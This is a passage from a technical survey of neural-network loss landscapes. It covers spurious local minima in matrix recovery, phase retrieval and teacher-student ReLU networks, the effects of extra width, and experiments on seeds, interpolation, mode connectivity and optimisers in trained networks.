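Some practical measurements don't satisfy the property unless there are enormously many of them. One example is the rank-one measurement aᵀMb, where a and b are known vectors, because it responds very strongly to the matrix abᵀ. *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) weakens the condition. The upper limit on the response has to hold only for matrices in the *tangent space* of the target, which contains the directions in which the target can begin to change without increasing its rank. For a broad class of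 random vectors, a constant times r(d₁ + d₂)log(d₁ + d₂) measurements of a d₁ × d₂ matrix then suffice. When r is close to the true rank, this exceeds the minimum possible number only by a constant factor and the logarithm. The result does not extend to matrix completion, where McRae expects a proof to need a penalty like the one of Ge and colleagues, or some other reason why descent avoids matrices with a few large rows.

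### Parity in a benign landscape

Linear networks are an easy case partly because they can represent only linear functions. *Tree tensor networks* share much of their algebra but can also represent nonlinear functions. Each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a map that is linear in each vector separately. A chain of such nodes is a linear network. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a node can perform any logic operation on two bits, so the network can evaluate any Boolean formula that uses each input once.

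This includes *parity*, the function that indicates whether an odd number of bits in a chosen subset are 1. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so an average over the data gives a learner almost no information about which subset is correct. Kearns proved that no learner restricted to such averages, at limited precision, can learn parities in a polynomial number of queries. Full-batch gradient descent modelled as such a learner therefore cannot efficiently learn some targets that a tree tensor network can represent.

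Furman and colleagues prove that the difficulty need not come from spurious minima. Their theorem concerns the population squared loss for any target that the network can represent. If a local minimum is *minimum-norm*, meaning that no other parameters giving the same output have a smaller sum of squares, then it is global and its loss is zero. Gradient descent with vanishingly small steps preserves the minimum-norm property if the initial parameters have it. Without the property, the proof still gives a continuous path from any point with positive loss to a point with lower loss, and the loss never rises along the path. Spurious minima can occur if the assumptions are relaxed arbitrarily.

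A second theorem shows that every other stationary point is *rank-deficient*, which means that some node uses fewer dimensions than its connections provide, so a smaller network could do the same job. Furman and colleagues checked both theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

These points can be extremely flat. One example is the parity of all n bits, with n a power of two and at least 4, on a balanced tree with two bits entering each of n/2 leaf nodes. Setting every weight to ½ gives a stationary point, where the network assigns ½ to both answers whatever the input. Near this point, moving a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power n/2 + 1. With 64 bits the exponent is 33, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most an amount of order 10⁻³³.

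A leaf with uniform weights passes on no information about its two bits. The loss falls only if the output correlates with parity, which requires every leaf and the root to have moved away from uniform weights. The first term that can lower the loss is therefore a product of at least n/2 + 1 small changes.

Degenerate saddles this flat are a plausible cause of the difficulty, but the proof covers only one point for one target and does not show that training runs pass close to that point. Kearns's result, by contrast, concerns the whole class of parities, with the subset unknown. Furman and colleagues conjecture that hard targets produce such saddles more generally.

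### Robust phase retrieval

An empirical loss can also have spurious minima when the population loss is benign. If the loss is smooth, the gradients and Hessians of the empirical loss approach those of the population loss as the sample grows, and researchers often use this to show that the empirical loss is benign too. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that a benign landscape can fail to transfer when the loss has kinks.

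Using absolute errors in phase retrieval makes the estimate less sensitive to outliers. The empirical loss is the average of |(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²| over n random Gaussian vectors aᵢ, where x* is the hidden vector, of length 1. The population loss, which is the expected value of this average, has no spurious local minima. Its minima are ±x*, the origin is a local maximum, and the remaining stationary points are the vectors of length about 0.44 perpendicular to x*. At each of these, the curvature in the direction of x* is about −1.57.

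For any fixed number of parameters d ≥ 4, however, the probability that the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as the sample grows without limit. Wang and colleagues explain this with a function of one variable,

Hₙ(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of n independent standard normal numbers. The population version is −t², because c averages out to zero, and it has a maximum at t = 0. In any finite sample, c is positive with probability ½. Close to zero, c|t| is larger than t², however small c is, so a positive c creates a local minimum at t = 0 with ridges at ±c/2. With 100 samples c is typically about 0.1 and the ridges are 0.0025 high. With 10,000 samples they are typically 100 times lower, but the chance that the minimum exists is still ½.

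If the disturbance is smooth, ct² instead of c|t|, the sum is −(1 − c)t², which has a minimum at zero only if c exceeds 1. With 100 samples, c would have to be more than ten standard deviations above its mean.

In the full problem, each measurement contributes a kink wherever aᵢ·x = ±aᵢ·x*. Choosing d measurements and a sign for each fixes a point where d kinks meet, and this point is a minimum if the kinks can balance the combined gradient of all the other terms. There are about nᵈ such points, and roughly one in n lies in a thin shell around the sphere of saddles, where the population gradient almost vanishes. In that shell, the combined gradient is of order √n in each of d directions, but the kinks can balance only a fixed amount, so the probability that they balance it is of order n^(−d/2). The expected number of spurious minima therefore grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1), or n² for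 six parameters. A second-moment calculation shows that these minima are not all confined to a few unusual samples, and yields the bound of 0.136.

Jiang proved the population result in 2021, but the group could not settle the empirical question. In August 2026 they began working on it with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which tested the conjecture numerically and proposed counting minima in the thin shell.

The bound appears to be conservative. In simulations with four parameters and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the random instances had a spurious minimum. But these minima seldom trapped an optimiser. With 100 parameters, Wang and colleagues started a noisy version of descent near the sphere of saddles, where the proof places the spurious minima, and it recovered x* in most runs once there were more than about four measurements per parameter. The theorem does not cover the case where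 d and n grow together, and it applies only to noiseless Gaussian measurements. Wang and colleagues also cite a proof that the same empirical loss is benign when it is slightly smoothed to round off the kinks.

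## Small networks with spurious local minima, and what extra width changes

Neural networks with one hidden ReLU layer can have spurious local minima even in the population loss, which does not depend on a particular sample, and gradient descent often ends in them. The clearest evidence comes from the teacher-student setting, where a student network with n hidden neurons learns to match a teacher network with k. When n is at least k, the student can copy the teacher, so the lowest possible loss is zero and every local minimum with positive loss is spurious. In this setting, the student is overparameterised if n is larger than k, regardless of the amount of data.

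Most of this work uses a very simple version. The networks have no biases, every output weight is 1, the inputs are normally distributed, and the teacher's weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular and have length 1. The loss is

F(w₁, …, wₙ) = ½ E[(Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼ·x))²].

Computing it needs no sampling, because for two vectors w and v at an angle θ,

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = (‖w‖‖v‖/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

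The loss is therefore an explicit function of lengths and angles, and so are its gradient and Hessian.

### A minimum certified by computer

The equations for a stationary point of this loss have no known closed-form solution, so Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, combined a numerical search with a proof. They ran gradient descent from random starting points until it almost stopped at a point with clearly positive loss, then proved that an actual local minimum lay nearby.

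Suppose that at the final point w the gradient has length at most ε and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ > 0, and that the third derivative in any direction is at most B in the surrounding region. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at any point a distance t away is at least

F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is below 3λ²/(8B), this exceeds F(w) at some distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the loss's lowest point in the ball lies strictly inside it and is a local minimum. The loss cannot change much over such a short distance, so it is still positive there and the minimum is spurious.

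The two-valley function x⁴ − 2x² + x shows how this works in one dimension. At x = 0.84 the slope is 0.0108, the curvature is 4.47 and the third derivative stays below 20.4 nearby. These values give a lower bound on the function, and at a distance of 0.005 on either side this bound is above the function's value at 0.84. A local minimum must therefore lie within 0.005 of 0.84, and the actual distance is 0.0024.

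Safran and Shamir checked the conditions with software whose digits are guaranteed to be correct, to rule out rounding errors. The smallest eigenvalue was the hardest quantity to compute, so they calculated it in ordinary arithmetic and then rigorously bounded the error. With six teacher and six student neurons, three of 1,000 runs ended near the same minimum, up to reordering. The smallest eigenvalue there was at least 0.0047. The true minimum was within 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ of the computed point and had a loss of at least 0.025.

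The theorem covers n = k from 6 to 20, and several cases with n = k + 1, for any number of inputs that is at least k. It also holds for nearly all randomly drawn teachers when there are many inputs, because random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular and a minimum with positive curvature persists under small changes to the teacher. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum.

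### Why a reversed neuron stays reversed

At the six-neuron minimum, five student neurons each come close to one teacher neuron. The sixth points partly the wrong way, with a coordinate of −0.60 along the teacher neuron it should match. Each of the other five has a coordinate of 0.31 along that direction, where a perfect copy would have zero.

The split of ReLU into |z|/2 and z/2, described earlier, explains this arrangement. The loss is L_even + ⅛‖S − T‖², where S and T are the sums of the student's and the teacher's weight vectors. Replacing a student neuron v with −v does not change L_even. If the student copied five teacher neurons and exactly reversed the sixth, L_even would be zero, but S would fall short of T by 2v, giving a loss of ½. Descent can reduce this loss by tilting the five correct neurons towards v, which brings S closer to T. At the minimum, the student's coordinates along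 v sum to 5 × 0.308 − 0.60 ≈ 0.94, close to the teacher's 1, and the loss is 0.025.

The two-valley function has the same structure, with ax as its linear part. In the network, the even part of the loss gives a neuron two equally good directions, and the linear part favours the correct one. Once the other neurons have supplied the missing linear part, little of that preference remains, so the reversed direction is still a valley.

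Compensating for the reversed neuron adds less error in a larger network. With k neurons, each correct one tilts by only about 2/k, which adds an error proportional to 1/k² per neuron and 1/k in total. If the reversed neuron can also tilt, the calculated loss is about (½ − 2/π²)/k, or 0.297/k. Arjevani and Field derive the same leading term in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*.

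Huang and colleagues show that whole families of spurious minima arise in this way, ordered by the number of reversed neurons. They use the fact that the loss depends only on the inner products among the weight vectors. With 17 student and 17 teacher neurons there are 442 such inner products, whatever the number of inputs, and they follow a closed set of differential equations under gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered at separate levels that matched the values calculated for each family. As more neurons are reversed, the others have to compensate for more, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

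### Success rates with one or two extra neurons

Huang and colleagues then repeated the 10,000 runs with wider students and the same 17 teacher neurons. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family.

| Reversed neurons at the end | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
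| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron removes the minima with a single reversed neuron but leaves many of the others. Only 81% of the runs with 18 student neurons ended in one of the listed families.

A second set of simulations in the same paper compares optimisers and gives different figures for plain gradient descent. Safran and Shamir also tested these widths, with 1,000 runs per width, a step size of 0.1 and smaller random starting weights.

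| Runs reaching the global minimum | 17 student neurons | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, family count | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| Huang and colleagues, plain descent | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
| Huang and colleagues, output weights also trained | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| Safran and Shamir | 10.3% | about 77% | 100% |

Across the rows, success is rare at equal width and much more common with one extra neuron. At 19 neurons, the failure rate is 22.5% in one simulation and 0.37% in another, a sixtyfold difference that would change how many restarts a user needs. The 22.5% looks like the outlier. Slow progress near saddles might explain it, since Huang and colleagues found that descent with fixed-length weight vectors lingers near saddles at this width.

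The benefit of adding a fixed number of extra neurons seems to depend on the size of the teacher. In Safran and Shamir's runs, the share ending at a verified spurious minimum rose steadily as the teacher grew.

| Teacher neurons | Same width | One extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

One extra neuron therefore almost eliminates failures for a teacher with 10 neurons, but half the runs still fail for one with 19. With two or more extra neurons, they found no spurious minima in students of up to 20 neurons. In Huang and colleagues' larger sample, 0.36% of runs at 19 neurons ended in listed families of spurious minima, which suggests that two extra neurons may also stop being enough as teachers grow.

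*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) covers more than perpendicular teachers, with 2 to 16 teacher neurons and 2 to 16 inputs. Training succeeded less often with more teacher neurons and more often with more inputs. In almost all settings, students learned most reliably from teachers whose neurons were as different as possible from one another, and least reliably from those whose neurons were most alike. The results were similar for ReLU and the smooth activations softplus and tanh.

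### Old minima become saddles, and new minima appear

Why does one extra neuron help so much? Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, answer by splitting a neuron w into αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. Averaging over normal inputs smooths out the ReLU kink, so the split point has well-defined curvature. If the two parts move by δ and −δ, the curvature is

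(1/α + 1/(1 − α)) δᵀHδ,

where H is a matrix that depends on the neuron's angles to all the others. Each other student neuron adds a positive term to H, proportional to its length, and each teacher neuron adds a negative one. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the split turns the minimum into a saddle.

Safran and colleagues' theorem applies to a spurious minimum of a student no wider than the teacher. If the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k, at least one neuron has such an H, and splitting it gives a saddle for every α. In the six-neuron example the lengths add up to about 5.98, just under the limit. They could not prove that every minimum satisfies this condition, but every minimum that descent found in their tests with 6 to 100 neurons did, and splitting any neuron in those minima would have given a saddle.

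The theorem covers only points inherited from the narrower network, so the wider network may still have minima of its own. Safran and Shamir had already found such a minimum with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons nearly match seven teacher neurons, and the other two both point away from the eighth, with coordinates of −0.19 and −0.49 along it. These two are not parallel, so they could not have come from splitting one neuron.

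Arjevani and Field prove that this kind of minimum persists with one extra neuron and becomes a saddle with two. One extra neuron is enough to turn the family of minima in which every neuron is reversed into saddles. The downward curvature is then only about −0.0075 for large networks, but these minima hardly matter in practice because descent from ordinary random starts does not find them.

Extra neurons also change the loss around the global minimum. When the student and teacher have equal width, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum is at least ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09, so descent from nearby converges quickly. Safran and colleagues show that with any extra neurons, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum where it is differentiable. Suppose two student neurons together reproduce one teacher neuron, and their weights move sideways by ε in opposite directions. Their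 combined output changes only for inputs within about ε of the kink, and by about ε, so the loss rises only as ε³. Descent along this path would shrink the loss as 1/t³ after t steps, instead of by a constant factor per step.

Such directions are rare, because the sideways movements must cancel almost exactly. Safran and colleagues prove that in most directions the curvature still leads back to the global minimum, up to an error term. Width also helped with speed in experiments on other networks. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports that wider student networks converged in fewer steps when trained with Adam or SGD. The paper also derives a lower bound on how much one more neuron raises the chance of starting near a global minimum. Starting near the minimum is a much stricter condition than starting in its basin, so the bound gives little information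 about success rates.

### Minima that survive at every width

Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no spurious minima. The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, described earlier, disproves this in general, because spurious minima persist at every student width. This is consistent with the splitting theorem, which requires perpendicular teacher vectors. The three vectors here lie in a plane, so they cannot all be perpendicular to each other. The theorem also guarantees a saddle only when a suitable neuron is split, and Zimmermann and colleagues split one for which the curvature is positive.

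The additional neurons in these minima are redundant. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with two inputs and positive output weights, the student's neurons point in at most 2k different directions at any stationary point, where k is the number of teacher neurons. Their teacher has three neurons, so a student with a thousand neurons uses at most six directions at a stationary point.

A learned linear skip removes these minima. Since ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z), a student with a neuron pointing in direction −v can set its skip to v and match the teacher exactly. The other neurons no longer need to tilt, and the reversed arrangement becomes a global minimum.

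The proof, which Zimmermann and colleagues checked in Lean, has to exclude every other kind of spurious minimum. It first reduces the problem to directions in a plane, where v and −v count as the same line. It then shows that at a spurious minimum the lines of the student's neurons would have to alternate with the lines of the teacher's neurons. This is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If they have the same number, the proof constructs a direction of negative curvature.

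The result requires the teacher's weight vectors to lie in one plane, so it does not cover Safran and Shamir's perpendicular teachers. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture a version without that condition, which would cover them. The result also does not guarantee that gradient descent converges. For finite data, Zimmermann and colleagues show only that a minimum has zero loss if no point within a fixed radius of it has lower loss and the sample approximates the normal distribution closely enough for that radius.

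Biases allow a much more general construction. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and every ReLU neuron has a weight between −1 and 1 and a bias of 2, then every neuron is active on all the data and the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). At the best affine fit, a small change to the parameters leaves every neuron active, so the loss cannot fall. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) proves that such a point is spurious if the target is not affine and every hidden layer has at least two neurons. The result holds at any depth and for any continuous, non-polynomial activation function with a straight, non-constant segment. ReLU networks also have spurious minima where they output only the best constant, because a whole layer can be inactive.

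These minima exist at every finite width, but the theorem does not give the probability that descent from a random start reaches them. The construction fails when the inputs are normal and the neurons have no biases, because every neuron is active on exactly half of the input distribution. The teacher-student minima are more informative about training because descent from ordinary random starts reaches them.

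### Guarantees for very wide networks

Guarantees exist for very wide networks, but they differ in the width they require and the results they establish. Here N is the number of training examples, and "overparameterised" means relative to N rather than to the size of a teacher network.

| Result | Width required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| No spurious valleys | N neurons, for one hidden layer and one output | A path to zero loss from any point, along which the loss never rises |
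| Neural tangent kernel | A polynomial in N | Descent reaches zero training loss |
| Mean-field limit | Infinite | Descent reaches a global minimum, for one hidden layer |
| Beyond the kernel regime | One layer wider than N times the number of outputs | Descent comes close to a stationary point |

A *spurious valley* is a region that no path can leave for the global minimum without first going uphill. A network trained on N examples has none if its hidden layer has N neurons and biases. Each hidden neuron's outputs on the N examples form a column of numbers. If the columns span all N dimensions, some choice of output weights fits the data exactly, and because the loss is convex in those weights, it never rises along a straight path to that choice. If the columns don't span all N dimensions, at least one is a combination of the others. That neuron's output weight can be moved to the other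 neurons without changing the network's output, and its input weights can then change freely until its column adds a new dimension.

As Zimmermann and colleagues note, width bounds of this kind can exclude spurious valleys without excluding flat spurious minima. Christof and Kowalczyk's minima are compatible with such bounds because they lie on flat sets, and a path can run along the flat part to a place where the loss falls. Gradient descent does not move along the flat part, because the gradient there is zero.

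The *neural tangent kernel* describes a regime in which the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Let e be the vector of errors on the training examples and J the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. With small steps, descent on ½‖e‖² changes the errors at the rate −JJᵀe. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel JJᵀ stays above some λ > 0, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt), so training cannot get stuck at a spurious minimum. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move so little that the kernel hardly changes during training.

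According to *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), all such guarantees need a width at least polynomial in N, and λ shrinks with depth. The hidden neurons also barely change under these guarantees, so the network learns few new features. Safran and colleagues point out that the kernel argument cannot explain how gradient descent learns even a single ReLU neuron from normally distributed inputs unless the student's width is exponential in the number of inputs. It therefore cannot explain why one or two extra neurons help.

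*Mean-field* analysis allows the neurons to move substantially. It describes an infinitely wide hidden layer as a probability distribution over neurons. The network's output is linear in this distribution, so a squared loss is convex in it. But descent moves neurons gradually and cannot transfer probability directly from one place to another, so convexity alone does not guarantee that descent reaches a global minimum. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes proofs that address this problem. One adds noise to the descent, which then converges to the unique minimum of a slightly modified loss. Another covers noiseless descent for networks and losses that satisfy certain scaling conditions.

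These results concern networks with one hidden layer, and extensions to deeper networks use varying assumptions. As Huang and colleagues stress, they also give no finite width at which the guarantee begins. They are therefore compatible with Zimmermann and colleagues' minima, which persist at every finite width. Chizat and Bach's 2018 proof, for example, assumes that neurons start spread over all directions, whereas the neurons at those minima lie in only three directions.

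### Beyond the kernel regime

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, removes the requirement that the parameters stay near their starting values. The theorem covers deep networks with residual connections, including a form of transformer, trained with full-batch gradient descent and squared error. The activation functions must be analytic, which includes tanh and GELU but not ReLU. Only one layer, near the output, has to be wider than the number of training examples times the number of outputs. With 10,000 examples and 10 outputs, that means more than 100,000 neurons.

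From almost every start, descent then reaches a point where the gradient is below a chosen tolerance. The descent lemma guarantees this if the loss is smooth everywhere the run goes. Wang proves that smoothness instead of assuming it, by showing that the run stays in a bounded region. The step size must be small enough for the curvature in that region, but it doesn't have to shrink in proportion to the largest layer's width, which kernel proofs usually require.

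The theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. The guaranteed decrease in the loss at each step is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at that step. For almost every starting point, this eigenvalue stays positive throughout the run, but it can shrink towards zero, and the loss may then level off above zero.

Wang also proves that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum. The gradient is proportional to Jᵀe, and if the rows of J are linearly independent, Jᵀe can be zero only when e is zero, which means that the network fits every example. But the excluded set can contain all the spurious minima, since stationary points usually fill no volume, and Wang notes that descent can approach such points from outside the set. The result therefore shows that spurious stationary points occur only where the rows of J are linearly dependent,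 but not that training avoids them.

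## What experiments on large trained networks show

For most large networks, nobody knows the lowest possible training loss. The exceptions are networks that fit their training data almost exactly. Squared error and cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer) cannot be negative, so a training loss close to zero is close to the global minimum. Language models trained on more text than they can memorise never reach a loss near zero, because earlier words don't fully determine the next one.

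Even when the lowest possible loss is unknown, a lower loss found by any method shows that earlier runs had not reached the global minimum. Comparing losses in this way cannot prove that a run did reach it, so researchers have turned to indirect tests.

### Repeated runs with different seeds

The random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. If minima of very different depths had large basins, runs with different seeds would end at clearly different losses, as runs on the two-valley function do.

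Language models pretrained from scratch with different random seeds reach similar final losses. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If these two effects were independent, they would combine to give about 0.0105, so either one alone seems to produce most of the variation, though five runs give only a rough estimate. The figures in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the loss curves of a 124-million-parameter model differ by 0.01 to 0.02 on average when one seed changes.

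The largest public collection of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which contains models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten seeds. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent within each size, except for two runs of the largest model whose loss suddenly spiked. Models trained with different seeds still differed in their answers to individual multiple-choice questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such differences may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to each next token. The predictions of different seeds converged early in training, then diverged, and then slowly converged again in larger models but not in smaller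 ones.

Results vary more when the data set is small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a specific task. On three of the tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points across five seeds. By comparison, three pretraining seeds in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gave average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

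Close agreement between runs makes it unlikely that pretraining depends on a lucky start. But the sum of 10,000 two-valley functions showed that runs can agree closely without ending near the global minimum. Pretraining runs also stop after a set number of steps, often while the loss is still falling, so they may not have reached a minimum at all.

### The straight line from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles between the initial weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ₁. They computed the loss at

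θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for values of α from 0 to 1. On a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, the loss fell smoothly along this line, in a nearly convex curve. The results were similar for most of the seven models they tried. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start, and the line for one generative model crossed a local minimum with high loss, which the actual training run had gone around. They concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize", but warned that they had picked networks already known to train well.

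The two-valley function shows why a smooth line is weak evidence. The value falls steadily from 0.063 at x = 0.5 to −0.073 at x = 0.838, yet that end point is the spurious minimum. The test can detect a ridge between the start and end points, but not a lower valley elsewhere.

The smooth curve also did not carry over to larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed it on MNIST, then tested two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a third, ResNet-50, on the much larger ImageNet collection. For the CIFAR-10 networks, loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50, it stayed there along the whole line, at a resolution of 100 evenly spaced points. Lines that started slightly later in training crossed barriers. The barriers appeared for lines starting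 from about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10 and step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet. They disappeared once the starting point was between 2,000 and 50,000 steps into training, depending on the network.

A barrier on the line does not predict a worse network either. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, initial weights, optimiser settings and depth of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Using less data lowered or removed barriers but reduced test accuracy. Adding depth raised the barriers for individual layers but improved test accuracy. When they restarted a run from the top of the barrier on its line, the new run trained faster and reached higher accuracy than the original.

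### Paths between separately trained networks

The loss usually rises to a barrier along the straight line between two good solutions, but a curved path may still connect them at low loss. For example, the objective (uv − 1)² is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2) and 0.32 at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25). The curve uv = 1 joins the two points, and the loss is zero everywhere on it.

Garipov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and Draxler and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found curves of low loss connecting image classifiers that had started from different random weights, a phenomenon called *mode connectivity*. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the curves to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that contain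 many separately trained networks.

Part of the barrier on the straight line between two networks arises because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so averaging the weights can mix unrelated neurons. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that solutions found by SGD generally have no barrier between them once the neurons of one network are reordered to match the other. In linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices, the zero-loss solutions form separate pieces that no path joins, one for each possible combination of signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two hidden neurons reverses the signs for the matrices on either side and so moves a solution to another piece. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to show that a path joins any two solutions once the neurons of one are suitably reordered.

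Reordering may be unnecessary in very wide networks. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes recent work in which increasingly wide models tended to have no barrier even without reordering. The proposed explanation is that the merged network behaves like an *ensemble*, a set of networks whose outputs are averaged. If so, a flat line between two wide networks is weak evidence that they are in the same valley.

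Transformers, the networks behind language models, have symmetries other than reordering, such as rotations of their internal vectors. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) matched these too, and reported straight paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between small language models of the GPT-2 type. The barriers for language models were not always small. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters on five text collections and measured how far the loss along a path rose above a straight line between the losses at its two ends. It compared the straight path after matching with a path that has one bend, positioned by training to keep the loss low.

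| Networks joined | Barrier on straight path | Barrier on bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained with AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Two trained with Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The bent path removes most of the barrier. The remaining barrier is in most cases several times larger than the seed-to-seed differences in final loss given above, though those differences come from other models.

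The end points of a perfectly flat path need not be global minima. In the factored two-valley function, for example, the curve uv = 0.838 is flat and consists entirely of spurious minima. Mode connectivity therefore rules out isolated minima separated by high barriers, but the whole connected valley could still lie above the global minimum.

### Whether different optimisers reach different solutions

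A loss barrier between two solutions is equally poor evidence that one of them is a spurious minimum. Zhang and colleagues constructed a data set for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons on which the weight limits implied by AdamW and by Muon select different solutions. Both solutions have zero loss, but every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½. They also proved that, in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions satisfying any one optimiser's limits form a connected set. The solutions of two different optimisers then lie in a single connected zero-loss region, though the two sets may not touch.

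In the GPT-2 experiments, Muon and AdamW led to different weights with similar loss. Muon's weight matrices had more even singular values. In one layer, the *stable rank* (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square) was 140 for Muon and 61 for AdamW. Along the bent path between the two models, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 while the stable rank rose steadily.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution each tends to find, not just for speed. In one of their examples, a small network learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network retained the earlier versions better when trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of interactions between weights, than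 with SGD or AdamW, even from identical initial weights. This example does not test the effect at scale.

The clearest evidence that ordinary training stops above the global minimum is that other optimisers reach lower loss. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of parameters, using SGD and a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. For each they ran 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. The quasi-Newton runs reached considerably lower training loss on all four networks, so the SGD solutions were not global minima. This does not show that SGD was stuck in spurious minima, because a noisy optimiser with a fixed step can also hover above the bottom of a valley. The barriers between quasi-Newton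 solutions were higher than those between SGD solutions on three of the four networks.

Larger comparisons mostly measure speed. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two image classifiers, starting both optimisers from matched initial weights. Muon had lower test loss in all 20 paired runs after the same amount of data. At equal training time, it led only on the image classifiers, because its more complicated update took over half of the time. A lower loss at a fixed budget can come from a better valley or from faster progress in the same one, and this comparison cannot establish which occurred.

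### Starts that do end in spurious minima

Researchers can test whether realistic networks have spurious minima by deliberately looking for them. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) used large biases to make a ReLU network linear on its training data, a construction that Christof and Kowalczyk later generalised. They proved that every local minimum of a linear model whose rank is at most the width of the network's narrowest layer corresponds to a local minimum of the deeper network with the same loss.

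They tested this with a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. First they trained a linear classifier, which reached a loss of 1.57, and copied it into the network. Then they tried several other initialisations with unusual biases.

| Start | Loss at start | Loss after training | Final gradient length | Lowest curvature found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random weights | 4.60 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
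| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Biases random from −50 to 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 | 0.005 | 0.0000 |
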